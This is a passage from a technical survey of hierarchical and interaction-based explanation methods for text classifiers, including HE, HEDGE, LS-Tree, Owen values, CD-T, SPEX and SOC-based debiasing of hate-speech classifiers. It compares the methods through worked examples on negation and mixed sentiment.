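In this tree, "not" reverses "good", and "very" then softens the score from −1.5 to −1.0. The other two trees can't show this softening because they lack the group "not good". The third tree lacks "very good", which scores 3.0. Because HE uses absolute values, its grouping is the same for both classes.

The scores HE displays are less helpful than its grouping. They come from leave-one-out, so a reader would see "not" at −4.0 and "good" at −0.6 form a less negative group at −1.1. With LIME instead, each level of the tree has its own regression. Ju and colleagues note that scores from different levels cannot be compared, so a reader cannot subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole.

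The earlier version, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, includes a proof that HEDGE's interaction is a special case of HE's formula. The proof covers only the case where the rest of the text is left in place, whereas HEDGE also averages over contexts where neighbouring spans are missing. HE with leave-one-out measures each pair in only one context.

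Using that single context limits how many times HE must run the classifier. A text of n words needs (n − 1)² interaction scores, or 361 for 20 words. Each score takes three runs, for a total of 1,083, and Ju and colleagues estimate that storing earlier outputs saves about half. HEDGE needs up to 3,040 runs for the same text, although it considers only adjacent spans. Dropping the connecting rule increases the number of possible trees far more than the number of runs. For 20 words, it raises the number of trees from 1.8 billion to about 8 × 10²¹, and HE examines only a tiny fraction of them because its search is greedy.

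### How much do distant words interact?

In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) merge only adjacent groups, using an interaction based on Shapley values and no parser. They consider interactions between distant groups small enough to neglect, and report that leaving them out had very little effect on their measurements.

One of those measurements, the density of unmodelled interactions, estimates how much a merge fails to capture. It adds up the interactions between the merged groups and their outer neighbours, and divides by a total that also includes the merged groups' own interaction and their Shapley values. For the merge of "very" and "good" in the example, the result is

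0.25 / (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.38 + 0.78) = 0.12.

This suggests that the merge misses little, but the ratio leaves out the strongest interaction in the sentence, between "not" and "good", because the two words are not neighbours.

Interactions between distant words can be small on average, yet one of them can still decide a prediction. Ju and colleagues tested this by restricting HE to adjacent groups, which made it consistently worse on deletion tests for both film reviews and sentence pairs. The restricted version still did better than word scores alone, so grouping neighbours accounted for part of the gain. On the film reviews, which are short, merging groups at random also did slightly better than word scores alone, so some of the improvement there may come from having more groups to choose from.

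Searching all pairs also has a statistical drawback. For a 20-word review, the first step compares 190 pairs instead of the 19 neighbouring ones. If removing words adds noise to every interaction score, the largest of 190 scores is more likely to be large by chance than the largest of 19.

### Poincaré Explanation: distances as well as scores

Poincaré Explanation (PE; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also lets distant words join, but chooses the pairs partly by linguistic similarity. It gets this similarity from two probes, matrices trained to extract information from a network's internal vectors. The probes map BERT's word vectors into the Poincaré ball, a ball of radius 1 that models hyperbolic space. Distances in the ball grow without limit towards the edge. A point at an ordinary distance of 0.5 from the centre is at a hyperbolic distance of 1.1, and a point at 0.99 is at 5.3. This suits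 trees, whose number of branches can multiply at every level.

The semantic probe learns a central point for each class and places texts near the point of their class. The syntax probe learns from sentences with known dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Its training makes a word's squared distance from the centre match its depth in the dependency tree, and the squared distance between two words match their distance in the tree. PE then gives every pair of words j and k a cost:

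cost(j, k) = −(contribution of the pair) + α₁ × (semantic distance between j and k) + ½ α₂ × (distance of j from the centre + distance of k from the centre).

The second distance term comes from the syntax probe. The weights α₁ and α₂ are chosen by a search over values from 0 to 0.5. PE puts all pairs in a queue, then repeatedly joins the pair with the lowest cost and adds the new group to the queue. The procedure resembles building a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network.

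The contribution should be a Shapley value, but PE uses a leave-one-out difference instead. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that attention does not depend on word order, that position vectors depend only on position, and that a pretrained language model can fill gaps from context. They therefore assume that a word's contribution to a small set of words is already included in its contribution to a larger one.

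The example sentence contradicts this assumption. "Good" adds 2.0 to the empty text, 2.9 to "very", −1.0 to "not" and −0.6 to "not very". Leave-one-out uses only the last number, while the Shapley value is a weighted average of all four, +0.78, so the two methods give "good" opposite signs. The argument about attention concerns word order, but the Shapley value averages over which words are present. A model that ignores word order could still react differently to "good" when "not" is missing.

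The substitution also affects the grouping. For the negative class, which the classifier predicts, removing "not" and "very" together lowers the score by 3.0, removing "not" and "good" lowers it by 1.1, and removing "very" and "good" lowers it by 0.5. If both α weights are zero, PE joins "not" and "very" first, although they barely interact, because "not" has a large contribution of its own. PE permits distant groups, but its contribution term favours groups that contain strong words, even when those words interact little.

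Positive α weights could change this choice, but then the probes would partly determine the tree. Chen, Li and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?" For the same classifier, one level of the tree groups "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when α₂ is 0.5, but "the" replaces "center" when α₂ is 0. The syntax term also uses only the depth of the words, so it gives a low penalty to two words near the top of the dependency tree even if grammar connects them loosely.

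They also offer a proof that PE finds the tree with the lowest total cost, but the printed version has a sign problem. It uses a formula that Sanjoy Dasgupta devised for clustering, which multiplies each pair's value by the size of the smallest group containing both members, and adds the results. Dasgupta's values measure similarity, so minimising the total places similar words together low in the tree. PE inserts costs, for which low means similar. With the costs from the example, −3.0, −1.1 and −0.5, joining the cheapest pair first gives

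2 × (−3.0) + 3 × (−1.1) + 3 × (−0.5) = −10.8,

whereas joining the most expensive pair first gives −13.3, which is lower. Joining the cheapest pair may still be a sensible rule, but the proof does not establish that it is optimal.

PE's clearest advantage is speed. It took 2.2 seconds per Yelp review, against 16.2 for HE with leave-one-out, 20.4 for HE with LIME and 70.3 for HEDGE. The paper describes PE as six times faster than HE with LIME, but by these times it is about nine times faster. The times cover building the trees but not training the two probes.

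### Phrases from a parser

A parser supplies the groups before the classifier runs. Chen and Jordan (2019) justify this in *LS-Tree* by arguing that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as valid interpretations. Their method scores only the phrases in a sentence's parse tree, replacing all other words with padding. It then uses least squares to assign each word a number, so that the sums over the phrases match the phrase scores as closely as possible. This takes one classifier run per node plus one for the empty text, or about 40 runs for a 20-word review with a binary tree.

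Suppose the parser divides the example into "not" and "very good". There are then five phrase scores to match: −0.5 for "not", 0.1 for "very", 2.0 for "good", 3.0 for "very good" and −1.0 for the whole sentence. The best fit gives −1.7 for "not", 0 for "very" and 1.9 for "good". These values sum to 0.2, whereas Shapley values would sum to the sentence's score of −1.0. "Good" remains clearly positive because the fit includes the scores of "good" and "very good" without "not", and only one of the five phrases contains both "good" and "not".

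LS-Tree fits the word scores with and without a phrase, and measures the phrase's interaction by how much the scores change. Both fits must exclude larger phrases that contain it, because they would carry the same interaction. In the example, adding "very good" raises the sum of the word scores by 0.6, and adding the whole sentence lowers it by 2.0. These changes have the same signs as the interactions in the original tree (+0.9 and −3.5), but they are smaller because least squares matches each phrase only partly.

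Chen and Jordan extrapolate scores for word combinations outside the parse tree. They prove that LS-Tree is the only consistent way to extend the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all sets of other words equally, to a game in which only some sets have known scores. The extrapolated score for "not good" is −1.7 + 1.9 = 0.2, but the classifier gives −1.5. The extrapolation is wrong because the interaction between "not" and "good", the strongest pairwise interaction in the sentence, lies outside the parse tree.

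A fixed tree makes classifiers easier to compare, since every model receives the same groups. Chen and Jordan used a fixed tree to measure how far networks depart from a bag-of-words model. On SST, the correlation between LS-Tree's word scores and the bag-of-words coefficients was 0.59 for a convolutional network, 0.58 for an LSTM and 0.47 for BERT. They also found that once a network overfits, the interaction scores vary more on test reviews than on training reviews, a warning sign that needs no labels.

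GrammarSHAP, by Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022), uses a parser too, but computes Shapley values at every level of the parse tree. At each level, the current phrases are the players, and a mask replaces all the words of a missing phrase at once. At the level of "not" and "very good", the phrase "very good" gets

½ × 3.0 + ½ × (−1.0 + 0.5) = +1.25.

This is close to the +1.17 from adding the two words' Shapley values, so grouping alone does not show that "very good" scores 3.0 without "not".

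### Owen values and partition trees

Shapley values for phrases do not determine how to divide a phrase's score among its words. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides the score by restricting the orders in which words can arrive. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes it, the members of the group being explained join the game one at a time, while each other group joins as a whole or not at all. If "very good" is a group, "not" cannot arrive between "very" and "good". This rules out two of the six possible orders, and averaging each word's contribution over the other four gives "not" −2.25, "very" 0.43 and "good" 0.83.

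*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses an equivalent description in two steps, where each member receives its Shapley value in a game whose payoff is the Shapley value of the group. The scores of the members therefore always add up to the group's score, here 1.25. The table compares the word scores for the example, with "very good" as the group wherever a method needs one:

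| Method | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −4.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Shapley value | −2.17 | 0.38 | 0.78 | −1.0 |
| Owen value | −2.25 | 0.43 | 0.83 | −1.0 |
| LS-Tree | −1.7 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The Owen values differ little from the Shapley values, so their benefit here is less computation. The partition explainer in SHAP, a library of Shapley methods, applies the idea recursively through a tree of nested groups. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the computation for M words is of order 2^M for exact Shapley values and M² for exact Owen values on a balanced tree. Mosca and colleagues timed three methods on 20 reviews, using a laptop. The partition explainer took 2 seconds per review, GrammarSHAP about 3 minutes, and adding up word-level Shapley estimates along the parse tree about an hour.

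With a limited number of model runs, the partition explainer often stops before it reaches single words and leaves the credit on a larger group. SHAP's *Partition explainer* presents this as suitable for text, where credit for a contiguous chunk makes sense. Mosca and colleagues found the results coarse because the explainer missed contributions below the sentence level, but they compared the explanations only by inspecting examples.

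Work since 2025 has applied the same approach to long or structured inputs. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides a reward model's single score for a response among the parts of the response. A reward model is a network that rates text so that a language model can learn from the ratings. The size of the parts depends on the length of the response, and for medium-length responses the parts are phrases from a parser. Owen values reduce the number of times the reward model has to run. For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) computes Owen values on trees built from the image data. It also gives a formula for trees of any depth, because the method was already in use through SHAP but had no clear published formulation.

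### Given grammar or the model's own grouping

In all these uses of Owen values, the tree comes from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues criticise LS-Tree for this, because a predefined structure cannot show what structure a network has learned. A parser will group "very" and "good" even if the classifier processes them independently. The interaction at that node would then be zero, which is informative, but no node would show which words the classifier combined instead.

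Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, trained LSTMs on SST, built explanation trees with a simplified version of ACD for sentences under 20 words, and measured their overlap with parse trees on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 29.7 for an LSTM with 50 hidden units and 30.2 for one with 500, compared with 27.6 for random trees. The smaller LSTM's trees overlapped more with left-branching trees (36.9), in which each word joins everything before it. This fits a network that reads from left to right, but converting ACD's trees to binary form may also have contributed.

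The low overlap could mean that the LSTMs combine words in ways that ignore grammar, or that ACD's joining score, which also counts the added word's own sentiment, does not reflect how they combine words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a tree built from the scores may not match how the model groups words.

Readability is an argument for using phrases, although nobody in this dispute has tested it with readers. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that HE's scattered groups do not fit an ordinary tree drawn above the sentence, so they show only the newest group at each level. They did not run a human evaluation because they considered a reliable one too large to afford. Chen and Jordan also did not test their assumption that people reject arbitrary groups.

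Letting any words form a group covers more interactions, especially those across sentences. LS-Tree parses each sentence separately and does not consider interactions between sentences. If a review ends "I take all of that back", the method can score that sentence but cannot show that it reverses the earlier ones.

An explanation could show a tree of ordinary phrases and list beside it the strongest interactions between words that the tree separates. For "not very good", the list beside [not [very good]] would have "not" and "good" at the top, with an interaction of −3.5. Measuring the interactions of all 190 pairs of words in a 20-word review, with every other word present, takes only 211 runs of the classifier.

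## From recurrent networks to transformers

Murdoch and colleagues wrote the CD rules for the gates of an LSTM. BERT and the classifiers that followed it combine words by attention and have no gates or cell state, so CD needed new rules. Methods that only run the classifier moved to transformers unchanged.

### What attention does to the rules

An attention head multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word, divides by a constant, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. The new vector is the weighted sum of the values. If a head updates "good" in "not very good" and the scores for the three words are 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Without "not", the weight of "good" would be 0.73, even though its query, key and value would be the same.

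In an LSTM, CD had to divide a sigmoid or tanh among at most four terms. In a transformer, the query and the key each split into β and γ, so every score is a sum of four products. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials over all the words. The resulting weight multiplies a value that also has two parts.

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scaling. If a phrase contributes (2, 0, −2) and the other words contribute nothing, the phrase's part becomes (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the other words contribute (4, 0, −4), the phrase's part becomes (0.41, 0, −0.41).

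Transformers also split rarer words into subword tokens, so the bottom row of a tree could consist of fragments that have no sentiment of their own. CD and SOC can score all the pieces of a word together as one phrase, but an additive attribution has to add up the pieces' separate scores.

Jin and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties when they applied SCD to BERT. They did not decompose the softmax, so the attention weights stayed as the model computed them. They also left the normaliser whole for phrases below a length threshold, assuming that a short phrase hardly affects it, and reported that this exception improved the results.

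The drawback is that a phrase gets no credit for redirecting attention. If "not" works partly by drawing weight away from "good", the effect appears as a smaller score for "good" and not in the score of "not". GCD's default rule treats LSTM gates the same way. The weights can also bring context back into a phrase's score, since the 0.24 for "good" depends on "not". The length threshold is a further problem for trees, because the rule changes at some node as phrases grow, and the interaction there compares a phrase scored one way with parts scored another.

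### CD-T: splitting the softmax

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, do decompose the softmax. Their method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), splits the queries, keys and values with Singh and colleagues' rule for linear layers, which divides the bias in proportion to the two parts. The attention step then has these rules, where d is the length of a key:

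```
β_score  = β_key · β_query / √d      γ_score  = full score − β_score
β_weight = softmax(β_score)          γ_weight = softmax(full score) − β_weight
β_out    = β_weight × β_value        γ_out    = full output − β_out
```

The table applies them to the head that updates "good", with "very good" as the phrase and invented numbers.

| | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 2 | 0 | 1 |
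| Actual weight | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Score from the phrase alone (β) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight for the phrase in CD-T (β) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Phrase's value for the positive class (β) | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the softmax is not decomposed, the head contributes 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 2.0 = 0.51 to the phrase's score. CD-T gives 1.07, because "not" no longer takes two thirds of the weight. If the head received only "very" and "good", the result would be 1.32. CD-T's result is lower because a score of 0 does not remove a word from the softmax, so "not" still has 19% of the weight.

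The same property makes every β score 0 when the query contains nothing from the phrase, so the softmax gives all positions equal weight. This happens to the start marker in the first layer, where its query doesn't depend on the text. In a 20-word review, "good" passes about a twentieth of its value to the marker, whether the head actually gave it 1% or 90% of its attention, and the difference goes to γ.

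A numerical safeguard matters even more for negation. Hsu and colleagues found that the equations can become unstable after many steps, especially where β and γ have opposite signs, so in those entries they set one part to zero and give the other the sum. In the LSTM example, "very good" contributed 0.76 to an entry of the cell and the rest contributed −0.48. The safeguard would replace this pair with 0.28 and 0, removing the opposition that an explanation tree is supposed to show. Their paper also gives no rule for layer normalisation, so anyone implementing CD-T from the text must choose one.

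These details matter less for Hsu and colleagues' purpose, which was to find circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Their sources are the outputs of attention heads rather than phrases. For each head, γ is its average output on a reference set, and β is its output on the current text minus that average. CD-T carries the split forward to the logits, and the heads with the largest effect become the targets of the next search. For these internal targets, the relevance of a head is the total size of β divided by the total size of γ. This measure ignores signs, so a head that works against the answer can rank as highly as one that supports it.

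Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks, two with the language model GPT-2 small and one with a four-layer transformer trained on text and Python code. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". CD-T's selection of heads matched earlier hand-built circuits with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while an earlier automated method often took hours. The hand-built circuits still reproduced the models' behaviour better than CD-T circuits of the same size. In the Python task, the average margin between the right answer and the alternatives was 3.2 for the CD-T circuit and 3.7 for the full model. The full model got every example right, while the circuit got only 57% right. Hsu and colleagues did not test whether CD-T would produce good explanation trees, since none of the tasks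 scores phrases or classifies sentiment.

### Running BERT on incomplete text

SOC and HEDGE work on BERT without new rules, but they depend on how it responds to the padding tokens that replace removed words. The attention mask normally hides padding from the other words. If it doesn't, padding in the middle of a review is unlike the inputs BERT was trained on. The mask token is more familiar from pretraining, but when it replaces "good" in "not very good", BERT may still encode some information about the adjective it predicts there.

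Direct Feed, which gives the classifier the phrase alone, worked well for Jin and colleagues' LSTMs but poorly for BERT. Whatever caused the poor results on BERT may also make the importance scores in a HEDGE tree for BERT unreliable.

Another solution is to replace each phrase with hand-chosen neutral text. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) does this for FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. It explains a report of strong earnings for the quarter by comparing it with "The company reported financial statement for this year". FinBERT gives the original an expected sentiment of 0.94 and the neutral version −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the time phrase. With three replaceable parts, there are only eight versions to score, all close to ordinary sentences.

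Chen and Guo prove that a phrase gets a non-negative score if substituting it for its neutral counterpart never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. In the example sentence, "good" fails this condition because adding it after "not" lowers the output, so the guarantee doesn't apply to negation. Someone also has to write a neutral counterpart for every phrase, which would be slow for all 39 nodes of a 20-word tree.

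### Integrated directional gradients

Gradient methods work on any transformer because they use only the gradient of the output with respect to the word vectors. Most of them score single words. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients a second time, to their own result, to measure how much one word affects another word's score. This method covers only pairs of words. In 2021, Sikdar and colleagues introduced integrated directional gradients (IDG), which scores groups of words taken from a parse tree. For each group, IDG adds up the gradient in the group's direction along the path from a baseline to the real input.

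*Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025) sets out the conditions that IDG scores should satisfy. No group should have a negative score, and a group should score at least as high as any group inside it. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. CD doesn't guarantee this because it works on the parts of the network rather than the function as a whole.

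A further condition, superadditivity, requires two separate groups' combined score to be at least the sum of their individual scores, so every interaction is zero or positive. In "not very good", the classifier's interaction between "not" and "very good" is −3.5, but IDG could not show a negative number there, any more than it could for "very" and "good". The tree can show that a combination matters, but not whether it strengthens or reverses the sentiment, because IDG treats importance as a quantity without direction. To find the direction, a reader has to compare the classifier's outputs for the phrase and its parts.

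Ballestero Ribó applied IDG to a BERT model trained on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset in which people marked the words that justified each label. At the word level, IDG matched these marks more closely than integrated gradients and SHAP did, but it was less faithful to the model. Its phrase scores did well on faithfulness measures that he adapted from word-level ones.

### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

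The best-documented application of phrase scores to BERT also concerns hate speech. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, by Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, addresses classifiers that reacted to group names regardless of what the text said about the groups. For example, BERT classified a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred between black Africans as hateful.

The main dataset was 27,655 posts from the social network Gab. Of the 24,353 training posts, 2,027 counted as hateful. Kennedy and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model and picked 25 identity terms, such as "muslim", "gay" and "women", from the words it weighted most heavily. They then averaged SOC scores over the test posts to find the words that pushed BERT most strongly towards "hate". The top 20 words included five of the 25 identity terms, along with slurs.

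The top 20 also included "nitrous", "niro" and "nihon", which have nothing to do with hate. All three begin with the same letters as a common slur, so the likely cause is a subword token they share with it. Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss this, but it shows that a word-level score can hide the subword tokens a transformer takes as input.

To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 terms and treated them all as not hateful. BERT classified 77.8% correctly and flagged the rest as hate speech. Deleting the terms from all the texts raised its accuracy to 89.8%, but the classifier then missed more real hate speech, because some statements are hateful only in combination with a group's name.

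Their alternative was a penalty during training. The classifier minimises

L = L′ + α × the sum, over the group names w in the text, of φ(w)²,

where L′ is the usual classification loss, φ(w) is the SOC score of the name and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because SOC averages over sampled neighbours, the penalty mainly restricts what the name contributes in general, and the classifier can still learn its interaction with a particular insult. A penalty on plain occlusion scores also restricts the interactions in the training sentence. The separation is imperfect, since SOC scores still include a word's typical interactions.

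To save time, they used five samples and a five-word window in training, compared with 20 samples and a 20-word window for analysis. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took about 20 minutes instead of five. The table gives the results for Gab, alongside those from *Reproducibility Report*, which repeated the experiment. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

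| Training | F1 on Gab | *Times* articles correct (%) | F1, repeated | *Times* articles, repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on occlusion scores, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on SOC scores, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on SOC scores, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

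In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty clearly reduced false alarms. The classifier flagged about 10% of the articles instead of 22%, and its F1 hardly changed. SOC's advantage over plain occlusion is less certain. At about 90% accuracy on the *Times* articles, SOC's F1 was 2.6 points higher, but results varied by about three points between training runs.

In the repeated experiment, every method scored lower on Gab, and the weaker SOC penalty raised accuracy on the *Times* articles by only four points. On a second dataset, from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, the original study reported an increase from 92.3% to 95.4% with the stronger penalty, but the repetition found a slight decrease from 91.9% to 90.9%. *Reproducibility Report* nevertheless counts the Stormfront improvement as confirmed. On a new Twitter dataset, both penalties raised F1 by about 15 points or more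 over ordinary BERT, and occlusion did slightly better than SOC. The evidence is therefore stronger for penalising phrase scores than for sampling the context.

The stronger penalty changed which words most influenced BERT's predictions. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking by average SOC score, while "infection" and "poisoned", which suggest dehumanising language, rose. Kennedy and colleagues also show SOC trees for a harmless post that the classifier labelled as hate before the penalty but not after. They acknowledge that the method doesn't handle posts that require reasoning across sentences, such as one that repeats an insult to several countries and then calls it "the truth".

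### Interactions in large language models

A large language model can classify a text without further training if the prompt contains the text and a question about it. The prompt may be hundreds or thousands of words long, so building an explanation tree can take many runs of the model. For 1,000 words, building an ACD-style tree by growing one phrase with SOC scores would take about 120,000 runs, and HEDGE would take up to eight million. Recent methods therefore look for the few interactions that matter instead of arranging all the words in a tree.

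*SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that handles more than 1,000 words or other parts of the input. It runs the model on many masked versions of the prompt and describes the outputs as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set of words. A term is multiplied by −1 for every one of its words that is missing. For "not very good", the eight scores give these terms:

| Set of words | Fourier term |
|---|---|
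| (none) | 0.21 |
| not | −1.06 |
| very | 0.21 |
| good | 0.41 |
| not, good | −0.81 |
| very, good | 0.16 |
| not, very | −0.06 |
| not, very, good | −0.06 |

With all the words present, the terms add up to −1.0. Without the last two terms, they add up to −0.88, so six terms describe the classifier almost as well as eight. A long text has far too many possible sets of words to test each one. SPEX assumes that only a few sets have large terms, which lets it find those sets using decoding methods from communications engineering. If the assumption is wrong, the method can fail.

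*ProxySPEX* (2025) found that these interactions are often hierarchical: a large interaction usually comes with large terms for smaller sets inside it. In the table, the pair "not" and "good" has a large term, and so does "not" by itself. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. The trees test which words are present but do not group them into phrases.

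SPEX outputs a list of word sets. *SPEX* lists as a limitation that it is unclear how much people can understand from the interactions it finds. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a "semantic gap" in the evaluation. The evaluation compared SPEX's interactions with facts that people had marked as a flat set of words, without combinations, and covered only a few datasets.

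Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, start from word scores and divide each one among the words that influenced it. To explain the score of word i, they keep i in the text and recompute its score with different sets of the other words present. The influence of word j on i is j's Shapley value in this second game. The part of i's score not assigned to other words is its score when it is the only word present.

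For "not very good", the Shapley value of "good" is 0.78. "Good" alone scores 2.0. If only "very" joins it, its Shapley value is 2.45, and if only "not" joins it, 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives an influence of −1.58 for "not" and +0.37 for "very", and

2.0 − 1.58 + 0.37 = 0.78,

apart from rounding. The division shows a strongly positive word that "not" has mostly cancelled. Every word's parts add up to its score, so the explanation keeps the convenient property of an additive attribution and also shows interactions between pairs. The same procedure works for scores from gradients or attention, where the influence of "not" on "good" may differ from that of "good" on "not".

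Baniecki and colleagues applied this to the language model Gemma 3, using a word score that passes relevance backwards through the attention layers. In a prompt about a radiology report, the strongest interactions included "chest" with "ct", but also "class" with "ify", two pieces of one word. The method also recovered more of the interactions that people had labelled in a set of prompts, including negations, than the word scores did. They describe this as a qualitative demonstration on a few prompts and did not measure faithfulness for language models.

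None of these three methods produces an explanation tree. Ballestero Ribó drew trees for BERT in 2025, but he used IDG, citing the difficulty of applying CD to attention. The trees and the lists could be combined without further runs of the model, because SPEX's terms predict the model's output for any set of words, including a single phrase from a parser. With the six largest terms from the table, the prediction for "very good" alone is 2.88, close to the actual 3.0. However, a phrase alone leaves out nearly the whole prompt, so its prediction would be least reliable if most of the masked versions used to fit the terms had kept a large share of the words.

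## Negation and mixed sentiment

The example sentence contains a negated positive word and an intensifier. Reviews also contain negated negatives, such as "not bad", and clauses that outweigh other clauses. The table shows these patterns with invented scores for positive sentiment.

| Pattern | First part | Second part | Whole | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated positive: not + good | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
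| Negated negative: not + bad | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Intensified positive: very + good | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +0.9 |
| Intensified negative: very + bad | 0.1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Overruling: she can act + but her choices are baffling | 2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Identifying the pattern requires the scores of the parts as well as the sign of the interaction, which is negative for "not good", "very bad" and the overruling clause. An intensifier pushes a phrase's score further in the direction it already has, while a negation pushes it back, though not necessarily all the way to the opposite score. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) gives "Not bad!" as an example of litotes, an understatement made by adding a negative, so a classifier that scored "not bad" as high as "good" would also be wrong.

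Two clauses of opposite sentiment do not have to interact. If the second clause in the table scored −3.5 instead of −2.0, the two scores would add up to −1.0, and the review would be negative because the complaint is stronger than the praise. Only the interaction shows whether "but" gives the complaint more weight than it has on its own.

Murdoch and colleagues discuss a review from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) that praises an actress in its first clause, then continues "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". The LSTM classified the review as negative. Of the five methods they compared, only contextual decomposition (CD) scored the first clause as positive. CD was also the best at separating long phrases of opposing sentiment across SST.

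Some sentiment labels don't account for one clause overruling another. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, label the reviews in seven of their eleven datasets by adding up the opinions that annotators marked, with two points for a strong opinion and one for any other. A review with two ordinary compliments and one ordinary complaint is labeled positive, even if the complaint is the reviewer's conclusion. Training on such labels does little to teach a classifier that "but" can make one clause outweigh another.

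### Extracting negations with CD

Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for negated phrases of fewer than ten words. The first of a phrase's two parts had to contain a negation word among its first two words, and the second part had to have a positive or negative label. Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted non-neutral phrases whose second part contained a non-neutral phrase. Their negation words were "not", "n't", "lacks", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "never", "none", "nowhere" and "remotely". They classed each negation as positive or negative by the label of the whole phrase, so "isn't a bad film" was a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" a negative one.

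For each phrase they calculated the CD interaction score, such as the score of "isn't a bad film" minus the scores of "isn't" and "a bad film". They compared the scores of positive and negative negations with those of all phrases shorter than five words. The two kinds of negation were clearly separate, and both lay towards the outer edges of the general distribution, so negations were among the strongest interactions that CD found in this LSTM. The result also rules out the possibility that a negation word simply lowers the score of whatever follows it, because "isn't a bad film" would then have a negative interaction too.

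Leave-one-out captured some of the negations, but its two distributions overlapped noticeably around zero. Murdoch and colleagues took this as a sign of many false negatives, meaning negations that leave-one-out scores as if the words did not interact. Occlusion scores give the wrong sign in this subtraction, but that would swap the two distributions, not make them overlap. The overlap more likely comes from the rest of the review. If other words already determine the prediction, removing "not", the negated phrase or both changes the output very little, so the subtraction gives almost zero.

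### Dissenting subphrases on Yelp

A second experiment used Yelp reviews to test whether a phrase keeps its own sentiment inside a phrase of the opposite sentiment. In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. With the other methods, the negative phrase determined the score of "favorite". CD gave similar results for "not worth the time".

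To test this beyond two examples, Murdoch and colleagues looked for phrases of at most five words that were strongly positive or negative and contained a subphrase of strongly opposite sentiment. Yelp has no phrase labels, so they scored each phrase's sentiment with a logistic regression on n-grams (short sequences of words) and required an absolute score above 1.5. The positive and negative subphrases had clearly different score distributions with CD, but nearly identical ones with each of the four other methods.

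The experiment supports CD as a way of scoring phrases, but the use of a regression to choose those phrases limits what it shows about the LSTM. The regression has no mechanism for negation. It can give "used to be" a negative weight only because that sequence occurred in its training data, yet it classified Yelp reviews almost as well as the LSTM, with an error rate of 5.7% against 4.6%. A model can therefore handle every phrase in the test by memorizing word sequences.

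### Diagnosing errors with trees

A tree can narrow down where a classifier goes wrong on a mixed review. Singh and colleagues give the example of a negative SST review that their LSTM classified as positive. The ACD tree shows that the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score becomes wrongly positive only when the two phrases join, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has learned an erroneous positive interaction between them.

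Checking that conclusion requires subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole sentence, which gives the interaction score. If the praise scored 3.0 and the complaint −2.0, they would add up to +1.0 with no interaction. The LSTM would then have failed to learn that the verdict overrules the concession, rather than having learned a wrong interaction. A missing interaction might call for more training reviews in which a concession precedes the verdict, while a wrong one suggests that something in the existing reviews is misleading. The colours of the tree show where the error appears, but only the interaction score can distinguish the two explanations.

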